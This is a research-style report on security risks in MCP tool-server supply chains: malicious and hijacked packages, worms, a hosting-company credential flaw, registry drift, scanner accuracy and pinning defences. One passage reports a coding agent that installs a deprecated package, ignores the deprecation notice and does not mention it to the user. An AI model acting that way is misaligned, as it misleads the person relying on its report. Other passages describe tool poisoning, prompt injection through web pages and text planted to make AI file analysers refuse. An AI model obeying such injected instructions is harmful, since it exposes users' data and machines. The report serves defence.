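A remote server can also attack the program that connects to it. In July 2025, the software security company JFrog (2025) announced a flaw that allowed this in mcp-remote, which lets hosts that support only local tool servers reach remote ones. The host starts mcp-remote on the user's machine, where mcp-remote runs with the user's permissions while handling messages from a server that someone else may control.

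JFrog found that a hostile server could make mcp-remote run operating-system commands as soon as the two connected. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients*, a local attacker who intercepted the connection could also exploit the flaw. Mitchell's *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems* (2025) reports that it affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and that version 0.1.16 fixed it.

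A similar flaw appeared more than a year later in OpenCode, a widely used coding agent. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, describes an attack that used the login web address that a remote server supplies. On Windows, OpenCode relied on a component that passed this address to PowerShell, the system's command interpreter, without marking it as plain data, so PowerShell could run part of it as a command. Pillar Security, the security company that found the flaw, says checking that the address looks like a normal web link would not have stopped the attack. The essential fix was a newer version of the component, which handles the address safely.

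Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, said malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks its product is supposed to withstand. That position is much harder to justify for remote servers than for local ones. A user who installs a local server has chosen to run its code, while a user who connects to a remote server has agreed only to exchange messages with it. The MCP project's own policy makes a similar distinction. It excludes some attacks between the two ends of a local connection, but covers them if an attacker can reach the same code remotely.

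Anomaly fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026 without publishing a security advisory or a CVE number. Pillar Security warns that ordinary vulnerability scanners will therefore not identify old copies of OpenCode, so companies may not know they need to update.

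## How malicious, altered and abandoned servers reach users

A harmful tool server has no effect until a host loads it, and users rarely get a server directly from its developer. They find its name in a registry, a search result or an AI model's answer. A program on their computer then downloads the code from a package repository, a public collection of ready-made software. The relevant ones here are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index. Other servers run at a hosting company, and the host connects to them over the internet.

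Things have gone wrong at each of these stages since 2025. The published reports give much better evidence of what the harmful code could do than of who lost data through it.

### A copied server under a free name

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. The code of its official tool server was on GitHub, but Postmark had never published it on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was free there. In September 2025 an outside developer copied the code and published it on npm under that name.

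Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version of the package to 15 September. More versions followed quickly, and the early ones sent email correctly. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that blind-copied emails to an outside address, which neither the sender nor the recipient could see. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. By 25 September the package had disappeared from npm. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the change, the developer deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation.

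As with any hostile local server, the attack didn't depend on the model. The harmful line was in the code that runs after the model makes its call. The tool's definition had no input for a blind copy, so even an approval dialog that showed every input would have looked normal. Hosts couldn't rely on the version number the server reported either, because it was still 1.0.0 in release 1.0.18.

Snyk's dates show that this package turned harmful within about two days, so it does not fit Koi's account of a betrayal of long-standing trust. Koi's warning that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful is still valid in general. Postmark says the developer built trust over 15 versions, but all 15 appeared in the same week. A user who takes a high version number as a sign of a mature product could easily mistake such a package for an established one.

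Koi also estimated that the package leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but acknowledged that this was a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use and treated those as 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the removal, so Koi's weekly figure covers most of the package's short life. One team may download a package many times, so there may have been fewer organisations. Koi's claim that the server copied every email is also slightly overstated, because in the code that Snyk published, the added line affects ordinary emails but not those sent from a template.

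OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also records that the package sent out email data from version 1.0.16 onwards. Neither Koi nor Snyk identifies a victim, and the number of stolen emails is unknown. Postmark's own service was unaffected. Deleting the package from npm did not protect people who had already installed it, because the installed package kept working and sending blind copies of their emails.

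### Lookalikes, forks and one doubtful case

An attacker who can't register a server's exact name may still fool users with a similar one. UpGuard, a security company, points out that where names are case-sensitive, an attacker can register `hubspot` next to the genuine `HubSpot`. Registries also differ widely in what they check. UpGuard describes GitHub's MCP registry as limited to official servers, and it had about 57. Smithery, which accepts community submissions, had more than 3,500, of which 92% were unverified. An unverified server's name is weak evidence of who published it, though the server isn't necessarily malicious.

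A fork is a copy of an open-source project that somebody else develops further. An attacker can fork a popular server, leave all its features working and add code that steals passwords. Users have no reason to be alarmed by a fork in itself, because most forks are harmless and many are useful.

*Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* is an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Its AI-generated summary describes lookalike servers and malicious forks stealing credentials over four months. But the entry also classifies the case as a hazard because no harm has occurred, and bases this on an article about future risks, including attacks with quantum computers. These two accounts contradict each other, and the entry names no server or victim, so it is poor evidence that the thefts took place.

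A laboratory test described on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, shows how such a server could work. Kaspersky's team published a package with three tools for programmers, which analysed projects and checked settings as advertised. Each tool also started the same hidden search for login keys, cloud credentials and saved passwords. The server sent what it found to an address that resembled GitHub's so that the traffic would look routine. The first warning came from a network sensor, not from the test machine itself. The test involved no real users, but it shows that a server can return useful results while stealing data.

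### Infected dependencies and stolen publishing accounts

Most of the code in a typical tool server comes from dependencies, which are packages written by other people that the server needs to run. Those packages usually have dependencies of their own, so an honest developer can deliver harmful code without having written or seen it.

In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 widely used npm packages, including `debug` and `chalk`. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* found that these packages were indirect dependencies of the official MCP development kit for TypeScript. Someone who installed a tool server while the malicious versions were available could have received the code, which was written mainly to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. Stacklok's quick scan found that a significant percentage of npm-based servers were at risk, but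 Stacklok did not report a theft from anyone using MCP.

Another campaign, Shai-Hulud, uses a worm, a program that spreads by itself. On each infected machine, the worm looks for the credentials that developers use to publish packages, then publishes infected packages from their accounts, so the next victims see a release from a developer they already trust.

In June 2026 a variant called Hades reached PyPI. SC Media reports that Socket, a software security company, first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages and then another 23 infected package versions. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers published the 8 June releases on PyPI without a matching change on GitHub. A user who checked the source code on GitHub before installing would therefore not have seen the malicious code.

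Socket found that the genuine packages the worm infected were bioinformatics tools, not popular tool servers. The attackers had created `langchain-core-mcp` and other packages with MCP or AI names themselves, apparently as bait. OffSeq's *Malicious code in openai-mcp (PyPI)* repeats a database record that describes `openai-mcp` as a lookalike of OpenAI's official Python library, published from a compromised account. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1072* (2026) also attributes the package's release to stolen credentials.

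The case of `ray-mcp-server` is less clear. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1074* (2026) also attributes the malicious release to stolen credentials, and dates it to 8 June. But OSV's separate record of the same package, *MAL-2026-5325* (2026), first appeared on 6 June, so at least some of the malicious code was probably public before 8 June. That record calls version 0.2.1 "compromised", which would fit a genuine package that attackers took over. However, the record for `openai-mcp` uses the same label, so the label alone doesn't establish that a takeover happened.

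The malicious code could run whenever Python started on the machine, or when a program loaded the package. It collected passwords from password managers, keys for online services, cryptocurrency and publishing credentials. The attackers also began the code with text asking for help with biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make an AI model refuse to analyse the file. Socket says conventional scanners still work on such code, but a company that relies on a model to sort suspicious files could miss it.

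The records show what the code was built to steal, but they don't list victims. There is strong evidence that the wider campaign stole credentials. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (August 2026) counted more than 3,800 public GitHub repositories containing credentials that recent variants of the worm had taken. OX Security did not trace any of these repositories to the packages with MCP in their names.

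### A clean package with an infected repository

The same OX Security report describes a related case in the official MCP registry. The entry for V.A.P.E., a tool server for cryptocurrency security, linked to a PyPI package and to the project's source code on GitHub. The package was clean, but the repository contained infected settings files for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, and opening the project in either program could start the worm.

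The registry held only a link to the repository, so OX Security overstates when it says the registry delivered the worm "directly". A user who installed the package without opening the repository would not have caught the worm this way. The people at risk were those who opened the repository to read the source code, including anyone who wanted to check the server before installing it. OX Security also mentions the prompt that asks users whether they trust a project's authors, so some victims would have had a chance to refuse.

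The repository was still online five days after the outbreak began. OX Security reported no infections through the registry entry, so it is confirmed only that an official listing led to malicious code. A scanner that examined only the package would have approved V.A.P.E. In the Hades attacks of 8 June, a reviewer who examined only the repository would have missed the malicious release.

### One weakness at a hosting company

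A company can avoid running strangers' code on its own machines by using a hosted server. Smithery offers hosting as well as a registry. Developers submit their source code, and Smithery builds the server, runs it and gives users an address to connect to.

In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that Smithery's build process used a setting in the submitted project without checking it. By changing the setting, they could read files on the build machine that were unrelated to their own server. One file contained a credential for the cloud service where Smithery ran its servers. The build machine needed the credential only to store finished programs, but the credential also gave control over the running ones.

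The credential gave access to more than 3,000 applications, most of them hosted tool servers. GitGuardian ran a harmless command on one, then recorded a server's traffic and found a key that a client had sent. An attacker could have done the same on other servers to collect the keys of thousands of customers, and could also have inserted hostile instructions into the results the servers returned. The users and developers of those servers had made no mistake and could have noticed little from the outside.

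GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the exposed credential the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian's researchers had gained access themselves, but they found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. Smithery appears to have fixed it before anyone could use it to steal keys on a large scale.

Suppose firm A's shipping-quote company had hosted its server on Smithery. Firm A would have had a contract with the quote company but probably wouldn't have known that Smithery existed. Firm A's access key would still have passed through Smithery's machines with every request. GitGuardian notes that most tool servers use such long-lived keys instead of OAuth's more limited tokens. It concedes that OAuth is only a partial remedy, because attackers stole OAuth credentials in bulk from the software company Salesloft in 2025.

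### When the agent chooses the server

In all these cases, a person could have chosen the server. Many developers now leave that choice to a coding agent. For example, they ask it to set up access to GitHub, and the agent decides which package to install.

Glow Labs, a security company's research team, examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing abandoned tool servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a session in which the agent installed an old example server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The old server's repository is archived, with a notice that no more security updates are coming. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

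Glow Labs' 98% figure covers only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, meaning one that its maintainers advise people to stop using. Because the sample excluded sessions in which the agent chose a current server, the study can't show how often agents choose deprecated ones, or whether they do so more often than people. It does indicate where agents get the names of the deprecated servers they choose, but this is partly an inference, because a transcript doesn't record which training text produced a name.

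Glow Labs saw the problem in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A likely reason is that models learn from tutorials and discussions that recommended a project before it was abandoned.

An abandoned server can be dangerous without containing malicious code. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's old example servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. If the agent follows a hostile instruction, for instance on a web page, the attacker can start any program on the user's machine. The user has approved web browsing, and only a call to the browsing tool is visible to the host. The maintainers had archived the server in May 2025 and told Glow Labs they would not fix the vulnerability in the archived version.

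Downloads of these servers continue. Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, and five of the packages ranked among npm's 100 most popular MCP packages. Glow Labs confirmed that agents install insecure software, but it had seen no attacks that used the four vulnerabilities.

Telling the agent to check first may not help. In one session, the agent looked up the package on npm, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't mention the notice to the user. Ordinary security software may also miss the problem. The program that starts the server downloads the server's package on demand, so the package isn't listed among the project's dependencies, and the installation looks like routine work by a trusted program.

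npm's rules prevent owners from removing the old packages. An owner can withdraw an established package only if it has a single owner, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no other public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, thinks the makers of hosts could block deprecated servers, although this would protect only the users of hosts that did so. He thinks retraining models to forget the old names would cost too much. He expects only repairs to the old code to protect the people who keep using it. Until then, companies can run checks before an agent's command takes effect, which many hosts already allow.

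### Why approved code doesn't stay the same

If firm A avoids these traps and approves a genuine, well-maintained server, it has approved only the code as it was that day. If the host's configuration names the server without specifying a version, the program that starts the server may fetch a newer release the next time it runs. Securelist describes how an attacker can exploit this in a rug pull, by offering a useful server, waiting until people trust it and update automatically, and then publishing a harmful version. This happened to users of `postmark-mcp` who updated from version 1.0.15 to 1.0.16 in September 2025. The operator of a remote server can make the switch without publishing anything.

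The usual defence is pinning, in which the configuration names one exact version and the launcher refuses any other. This would have protected a user who had pinned `postmark-mcp` at 1.0.15 from the blind copies, but not one who had pinned it at 1.0.18. A pin may also cover much less code than users think.

In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) reports on tests by the network security company Corelight. A server on a Corelight administrator's computer was pinned to one release. Over five weeks, its configuration and version number stayed the same, but it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption library, a library for handling login tokens and the MCP development kit.

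The developers of many servers publish a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency and a digest, a short code calculated from the package's contents. If a package differs by a single character, its digest no longer matches. The launcher for one server that Corelight examined ignored the lock file. It installed the pinned version of the server but chose the versions of about 60 dependencies again each time it rebuilt the installation.

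The AI assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts used a saved copy, but the computer still rebuilt the server often. It had stored 19 different builds of the same release, roughly one for every two days. A hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours before someone removes it, and a computer that rebuilds its servers every other day is much more likely to download during that window than one that installs them once.

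These changes were not attacks, and Corelight reported no harm from them. Most new versions of a dependency are ordinary updates, and some fix security flaws. But the test shows how a malicious version could get in. The machine would have been a valuable target because its tool servers made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public repository, either at every start or whenever someone installs or rebuilds the server. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, says that every administrator he has spoken to had at least one such server. That claim is harder to check than the 23 installation instructions, and the administrators who talk to a security company's employee are not a random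 sample. After Lagermann reported the instructions, one vendor began to repackage its server, and a company that runs an exchange for AI agents changed its review process.

Corelight also tested freezing servers as a remedy. It pinned each of five servers to an exact state of its source code, installed it once from a lock file with digests, started it directly and switched off its update checks. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the first day's every time. This is good evidence that freezing prevents silent changes to local servers. Freezing doesn't show that the code was safe to begin with, and it can't prevent changes to a remote server.

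Frozen code also misses fixes. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them were important for security. If nobody updates such a server, it gradually becomes like the abandoned ones that Glow Labs found, with known flaws and no fixes. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning, with a record of what changed. Firm A, a furniture maker, may have nobody to do that work and would then have to rely on the quote company or a hosting service.

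## How common the weaknesses are among published servers

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, tried to measure how common these weaknesses are across the whole official MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026. The registry was less than a year old, and most of its servers were obscure. The median server had one GitHub star, a mark of approval from a user.

### Correcting the scanner's errors

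Kraishan fetched source code for 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of the registry. Many of the others had no usable link to GitHub, and 2,548 linked to a repository that no longer existed. A scanner searched the code for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. It read at most 40 files per repository and never ran a server. It flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one weakness, and 11.1% for at least one that Kraishan rates as high severity.

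A pattern match may be a false alarm, so Kraishan had one person check 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes with findings. Of these, 165 (56%) were real. The same person also read 120 files where the scanner had found nothing, for a total of 414 labelled rows.

The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for unauthenticated exposure. Of the 42 findings checked, 30 were real, so the precision, or share of findings that are real, was 0.71. Multiplying the flagged rate by the precision removes the expected false alarms and gives a corrected rate of about 6.8%. The scanner flagged 1.06% of servers for command injection, in which a server may run part of its input as a command. Only seven of the 42 findings checked were real, a precision of 0.17, so the corrected rate is about 0.18%.

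| Weakness | Flagged | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Broader permissions than needed | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
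| Forwarding the caller's token | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | not measured | not measured |

Pattern matching detects some weaknesses more precisely than others. A dependency without a version number is visible in a single line, but detecting command injection requires tracing where a piece of text ends up in the program, which pattern matching can't do.

After correction, about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a high-severity weakness, and about one in 15 exposes an unauthenticated surface. Kraishan concludes that one in nine exposes such a surface, but that is the uncorrected rate for all high-severity classes together. Even a real exposure finding concerns only the code, such as a setting that accepts connections from any network or switches off the login. The server may still be behind a company's firewall.

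Kraishan treats the corrected rates as lower bounds because the scanner also misses real weaknesses. Two of the 120 files without findings contained one, a miss rate of 1.7%, which Kraishan calls small. The scanner read 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed a weakness in about 4,000 files, close to its total of 4,719 findings. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but both involved forwarded tokens, so the true rate for that class could be well above 0.54%.

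### No overt tool poisoning

The scanner found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, although the attack often succeeds in laboratory tests. The true rate may still be above zero. When a scan of n servers finds no cases, the formula Kraishan uses gives it an upper bound of 3.84 / (n + 3.84) at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.027%, or about one server in 3,700. If poisoning that the scanner could recognise were more common than that, this scan would probably have found some.

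The true bound may be higher, because the scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions and found definitions in only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. If it couldn't check the others for poisoning, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

The four patterns for this class cover orders to ignore earlier instructions, to hide actions from the user, or to read password files first, as well as the emphatic tags used in published attacks. Kraishan acknowledges that disguised instructions would escape them. The poisoned quote tool in firm A's purchase would probably escape too, because its false claim that carriers need the price list for insurance matches none of them. The scanner also could not detect hostile text in a tool's results, or a definition that a remote server's operator had changed without updating the public code.

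Two other studies report much more poisoning. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 5.5%, and *Exposed by Design* flagged 47 of 414 live servers. False alarms could account for much of this, since the simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tried flagged 7% of harmless descriptions. *Exposed by Design* also has not measured how accurate its individual tests are, so its 47 flags are weak evidence that anyone planted hostile instructions.

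### How often servers change under the same name

Silent drift is a change in what a server offers or where it points while its name stays the same. Kraishan measured it by comparing successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address, and 40.6% had changed silently. The addresses of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the machine.

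The 40.6% figure includes many changes that are probably harmless. Every edit to a server's description counts as silent drift, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or states a new purpose, and 36.4% of the servers had at least one such edit. The registry limits these descriptions to 100 characters, and they are separate from the tool descriptions a model reads (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*).

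The percentages also leave out servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the registry. Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 75.2% of the servers seen often enough to compare never changed their entry. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, and the most active 5% of servers made 61% of all changes. The two studies use different periods and definitions, but both suggest that most entries stay the same while a minority change often.

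Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan's conclusion that a typical user's review is out of date on the day of installation would be true only for someone who reviewed the server on the day it was published. Bharti found that changes are most frequent in a server's first week, which suggests that many are made by developers tidying up a new release.

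Neither study could detect changes to tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the published packages of 515 servers instead. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

A server's behaviour can change even when its version doesn't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly called 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks, with every server pinned to one version. Seven tools stopped giving the answers the researchers had recorded, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. The sample is small, and a different answer may be harmless. Corelight's tests showed that a pinned server may still load new dependencies, which is one way its behaviour can change.

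### Why a migration looks like a takeover

Suppose firm A's shipping-quote company changes its cloud provider and publishes a new registry version with the same server name and a new address. A thief who had stolen the company's publishing account could submit the same kind of record to the registry, but with the address of the thief's own machine.

The registry does check who may use a name. According to Bharti, 71.8% of names are tied to a GitHub account and the rest to a web domain whose ownership the registry has verified. A stranger therefore can't simply claim the quote company's name. But the check shows only that the publisher controls the account or domain, so a thief with stolen credentials would also pass it.

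Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine migrations and presents no evidence that any was a takeover. MCP doesn't notify clients of a move. If firm A's host looks up the server's address again, it will send its requests and access key to the new machine. If the host saved the old address at installation, it will keep using that one.

Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suspects that careless development explains both the drift and the findings. The comparison did not adjust for a project's age or code size, which are both associated with more findings. Frequent changes may be a reason to look more closely at a server, but they don't show that it is unsafe.

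### Stars as a guide to safety

A user who can't read code may choose the server with the most stars. Across the 14,353 servers Kraishan studied, stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings (0.008). The most popular tenth did somewhat better, with 7.5% flagged for a high-severity weakness compared with 11.1% overall.

Kraishan also reports a peak of 18.6% in the second-least popular tenth, and suggests that these servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. But about half the servers have no stars, so the lowest tenths are equally unpopular, and the peak must come from the order in which Kraishan sorted the tied servers.

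Stars look more useful once code size and age are held constant. The odds of a high-severity finding are then roughly one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for a similar server with none. Popular servers tend to have more code, which gives the scanner more chances to find weaknesses and to raise false alarms, so the raw correlation may understate how much safer popular servers are. However, users choose between real servers, which differ in size and age. Even together, the visible signs in Kraishan's model, including stars, recent maintenance and a licence, explain little about which servers have weaknesses.

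*Stars Don't Save You*, a study of 9,695 servers by the security vendor TrendAI, similarly found that verified servers had nearly as many security issues on average as unverified ones. A verification badge may still help users avoid impostors, which is a different problem from badly written code.

### Testing servers on the open internet

For *Exposed by Design*, an independent researcher tested live servers in July 2026 because source code doesn't show how operators run them. The researcher found addresses through registries, code-sharing sites and search engines for internet-connected machines, and sent each one an opening MCP message. Over four scans, 640 servers replied correctly. The researcher ran automated security tests on 414 of them, checked the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities. One server, for example, put users' search text directly into a database query,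 which let a caller change the query itself.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of these required a fixed token or key, although the study's discussion calls all 380 unauthenticated. In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) needed no credential. The researcher left out servers that answered the opening message with a login error, which probably raised the share without OAuth.

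*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* covers 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.6% had no authentication, 29.0% used a fixed token or key, and 30.5% used OAuth. In a random sample of the servers without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses. All 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could test fully had at least one flaw in their login process.

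The high turnover in *Exposed by Design* comes from its last two scans, about 72 hours apart. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the fourth. The study attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as test versions and programs on developers' laptops. That is plausible, but if such servers were constantly being replaced, the fourth scan should also have found many new ones, and it found only 25. Temporary outages or blocked scans may explain part of the drop. *MCPEvol-Bench* measured a much slower decline among remote servers listed on Smithery, where the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks.

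Registry entries last much longer than the servers behind them. At the end of Bharti's 89-day study, only 133 of the 19,099 servers that had ever appeared in the registry were missing from it. A current listing is therefore weak evidence that a server still works or that anyone maintains it.

### Why earlier counts differ

Hasan and colleagues made one of the first large counts in June 2025, when MCP was about six months old. They ran a general code checker on 1,899 open-source servers and found vulnerabilities in 7.2%, most often exposed passwords or keys. Kraishan's corrected figure of 7.6% is close only by coincidence, because the two studies used different lists of weaknesses. Kraishan's figure consists mostly of unauthenticated exposure and excludes careless handling of passwords and keys.

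*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined six marketplaces and found that more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value, including placeholders and abandoned copies. Removing these left 8,060 servers. The paper also reports that 21.9% of the servers had been inactive for over a year. MCP itself was less than a year old, so the data may include older projects that were never MCP servers.

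*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) covered far more entries. Kraishan cites its totals as 67,057 entries in six registries and 833 vulnerable servers. Dividing the second number by the first would understate the rate of vulnerable servers, because the same server can appear in several registries. Guo and colleagues found 41.9% of projects in more than one marketplace.

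The number of vulnerabilities reported can depend even more on the detector than on which servers are scanned. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched about 19,000 repositories and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities on its first run, nearly one per repository, before a second agent reviewed the results. Kraishan's scanner produced about one finding for every three servers, and close to half of the findings checked by hand were false alarms. A raw count from either detector is hard to interpret until someone has measured the detector's error rate.

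*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 24 genuine MCP vulnerabilities among 119 CVE records as of February 2026. Command injection was one of the three main types, although Kraishan's corrected rate for it is only 0.18%. Researchers tend to look for and report the flaws that do the most damage, so a rare weakness can be common in the CVE catalogue.

### From prevalence to risk

Kraishan's rates count every server once, however many users it has. A flaw in a server that nobody runs does no harm, but it raises the rates as much as a flaw in a widely used server, which can affect every company that loads it. Anthropic's old GitHub server, which agents still install, would count the same as a student's unfinished project. Weighting the rates by actual use would give a better estimate of risk, but neither stars nor downloads measure use well.

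The harm also depends on what a server can reach and whether anyone attacks it. Kraishan argues that unsafe defaults are a bigger problem than attackers, because exposed servers are common and the scanner found no poisoned ones. The defaults are worth fixing, since a few recurring settings cause most of the exposure. But a malicious server endangers everyone who installs it, while an accidental weakness does harm only if an attacker finds it. A single package such as `postmark-mcp` would be less than 0.005% of a registry this size, well below the upper bound of 0.027%.

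Firm A therefore can't treat 7.6% as the chance that one of its two servers is unsafe. The official registry may not include either server, and the quote company's server matters more to firm A than thousands of servers it will never load. If that server doesn't check who is calling, a stranger could read firm A's orders, even if the average server is safe.

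## Checking a tool server before and after it is installed

Firm A can't infer from average rates whether its shipping-quote server is safe, so it has to check that server. It can check when it finds the server in a list, when it first connects, each time its host loads the tools and on every call. Most defences work at only one of these points.

### What the official registry checks

The official MCP registry's name check stops strangers from listing a server under the quote company's domain, but they can still buy a similar domain and list a server under that.

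For each version of a server, the registry stores a short description, any packages and web addresses, and the publication date, but no tool definitions. So Firm A can't learn from the registry what text the quote server will put into its model's context, or whether that text has changed. Kraishan describes signing, proof of a package's origin and automated malware review as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. Older package registries developed these safeguards over a decade.

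Reviewing every entry by hand would be hard. Bharti recorded 3,510 active servers on 30 April 2026 and 18,966 on 28 July, a net gain of about 170 a day. A short curated list, such as GitHub's, is easier to review but less likely to include a small shipping company's server.

Reviewers also see a server only as it is at the time of review. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, point out that a registry can examine only what a publisher submits, but a rug pull may become visible only when the tool runs. Leaving the review to users is no better. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites an earlier study by Song and colleagues in which many users struggled to recognise malicious servers.

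### How often scanners are wrong

Automated scanners can check far more servers than people can. Cisco offers one that searches tool definitions for suspicious text. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested the scanner's offline rules on 1,871 recorded sessions with tool servers, 731 of them malicious. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its alarms were practically useless for identifying malicious sessions. Some attacks used reworded instructions that the rules didn't match. Others changed only the server's code, which scanning tool definitions can't detect.

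Cisco's scanner can also use a language model to judge the descriptions. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested this feature, using GPT-5.4, on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 in which two experts had found no vulnerabilities of the same kind. It also tested MCPSafetyScanner, which uses AI agents to probe a server from outside, and the paper's own tool, which traces inputs through the source code and then tries to exploit any weakness it finds. The vulnerabilities were programming mistakes, such as running part of an input as a command, so the test doesn't show how well the scanners detect malicious servers.

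| Scanner | What it had to find | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, offline rules | Malicious sessions | 16.3% | 84.1% |
| Cisco, with GPT-5.4 | Vulnerable servers | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Vulnerable servers | 43.1% | 63.8% |
| VIPER-MCP | Vulnerable servers | 0% | 7.7% |

The test favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. If all ten of its misses were among the other 63, it would have missed about 16% of those, still far below the other scanners' overall miss rates. Reading the code seems to help a lot with finding this kind of flaw, but firm A can't obtain the code of most remote servers.

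False alarms are a bigger problem for a registry than for firm A. Suppose 76 of 1,000 servers are vulnerable, close to Kraishan's corrected rate for high-severity weaknesses. With the error rates of Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.4, a reviewer would get about 248 alarms, only 20 of them real, and would miss the other 56 vulnerable servers. Firm A has only two servers and can investigate every alarm, but a clean result is weak evidence that a server is safe.

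### Signatures and build attestations

A publisher can sign a package or a tool definition with a secret key. The signature proves who published it but doesn't prove that it is harmless. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed every version, including the one that copied users' emails to an outside address. Firm A also needs to know which key belongs to the quote company, because an impostor can sign with its own key.

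A build attestation is a signed statement of which source code a package came from and which system built it. In June 2026, the Hades attackers published packages on PyPI without a matching change on GitHub. A launcher that required an attestation from each project's usual build system would have refused those releases, unless the attackers had also gained control of that system. An attestation doesn't help if the harmful code is in the public source, because it would correctly link the package to that code.

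### Pinning a tool definition

Firm A can pin a local server's package and dependencies by digest, although frozen code also misses security fixes. It never receives the code of a remote server such as the quote company's, so it has no package to pin. But its host does receive the tool definitions, and it can pin those:

1. When firm A approves the quote server, the host fetches the complete definition of each tool, including the descriptions of individual input fields.
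2. The host puts each definition into a standard form, with the same field order and spacing every time, so that differences in layout don't matter.
3. It calculates a digest of the result with a function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a code of 64 characters. It stores the digest with a copy of the approved text.
4. Each time the host loads the tools, it repeats the calculation and compares the new digest with the stored one. This includes any refresh during a session.
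5. If the digests match, the model may see the tool. If they differ, or if a tool is new, the host withholds that tool, shows what has changed and asks for approval again.

The comparison requires little storage. Bharti likewise converted registry records to a standard form and hashed them with SHA-256, and 89 days of compressed history took up 1.3 megabytes.

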